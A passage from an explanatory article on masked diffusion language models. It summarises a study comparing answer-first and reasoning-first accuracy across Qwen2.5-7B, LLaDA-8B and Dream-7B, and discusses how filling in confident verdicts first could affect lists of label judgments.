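Both designs require control over the model or the software that runs it. Users of most commercial models can only send separate queries and rely on the provider's cache.

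### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models do not have to generate the entries of a list in the order in which they appear. A masked diffusion model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks. At each step it predicts every blank, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and leaves the rest blank for the next step, so it can fill in the last word before the first.

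Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Out of Order* by asking models to solve maths problems with either the reasoning or the answer first. Putting the answer first reduced accuracy by up to 67% in relative terms for Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, and by up to 14% for the diffusion model LLaDA-8B. The reduction was up to 46% for Dream-7B, a diffusion model adapted from a left-to-right one, so a model's training seems to matter as well as how it generates text.

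On simple sums, LLaDA settled on an answer after about 10 of 256 steps, but on the hardest formulas it did not do so until about step 203, after filling in much of the reasoning. When the researchers made it generate text from left to right, it settled on answers to the hardest formulas after about 13 steps. Even when it settled on an answer late, LLaDA got almost all of the hardest problems wrong.

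Yu and colleagues did not test lists of judgments, but the mechanism suggests that the model would fill in its surest verdicts first, wherever they stood in the list, and that those verdicts could then influence the doubtful ones. In the earlier two-label example, the model would accept B at 0.60 before considering A at 0.55, and then reject A. The answer would no longer depend on the order of the labels in the prompt, but it would still differ from the result of two separate queries, where the model accepts both labels.

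This assumes that position doesn't affect the model's confidence, but Kumar's experiments with diffusion models showed that it can. A diffusion model can save time by filling in several blanks in one step, but it then chooses each of those verdicts without seeing the others, so they can contradict each other as separate answers can.
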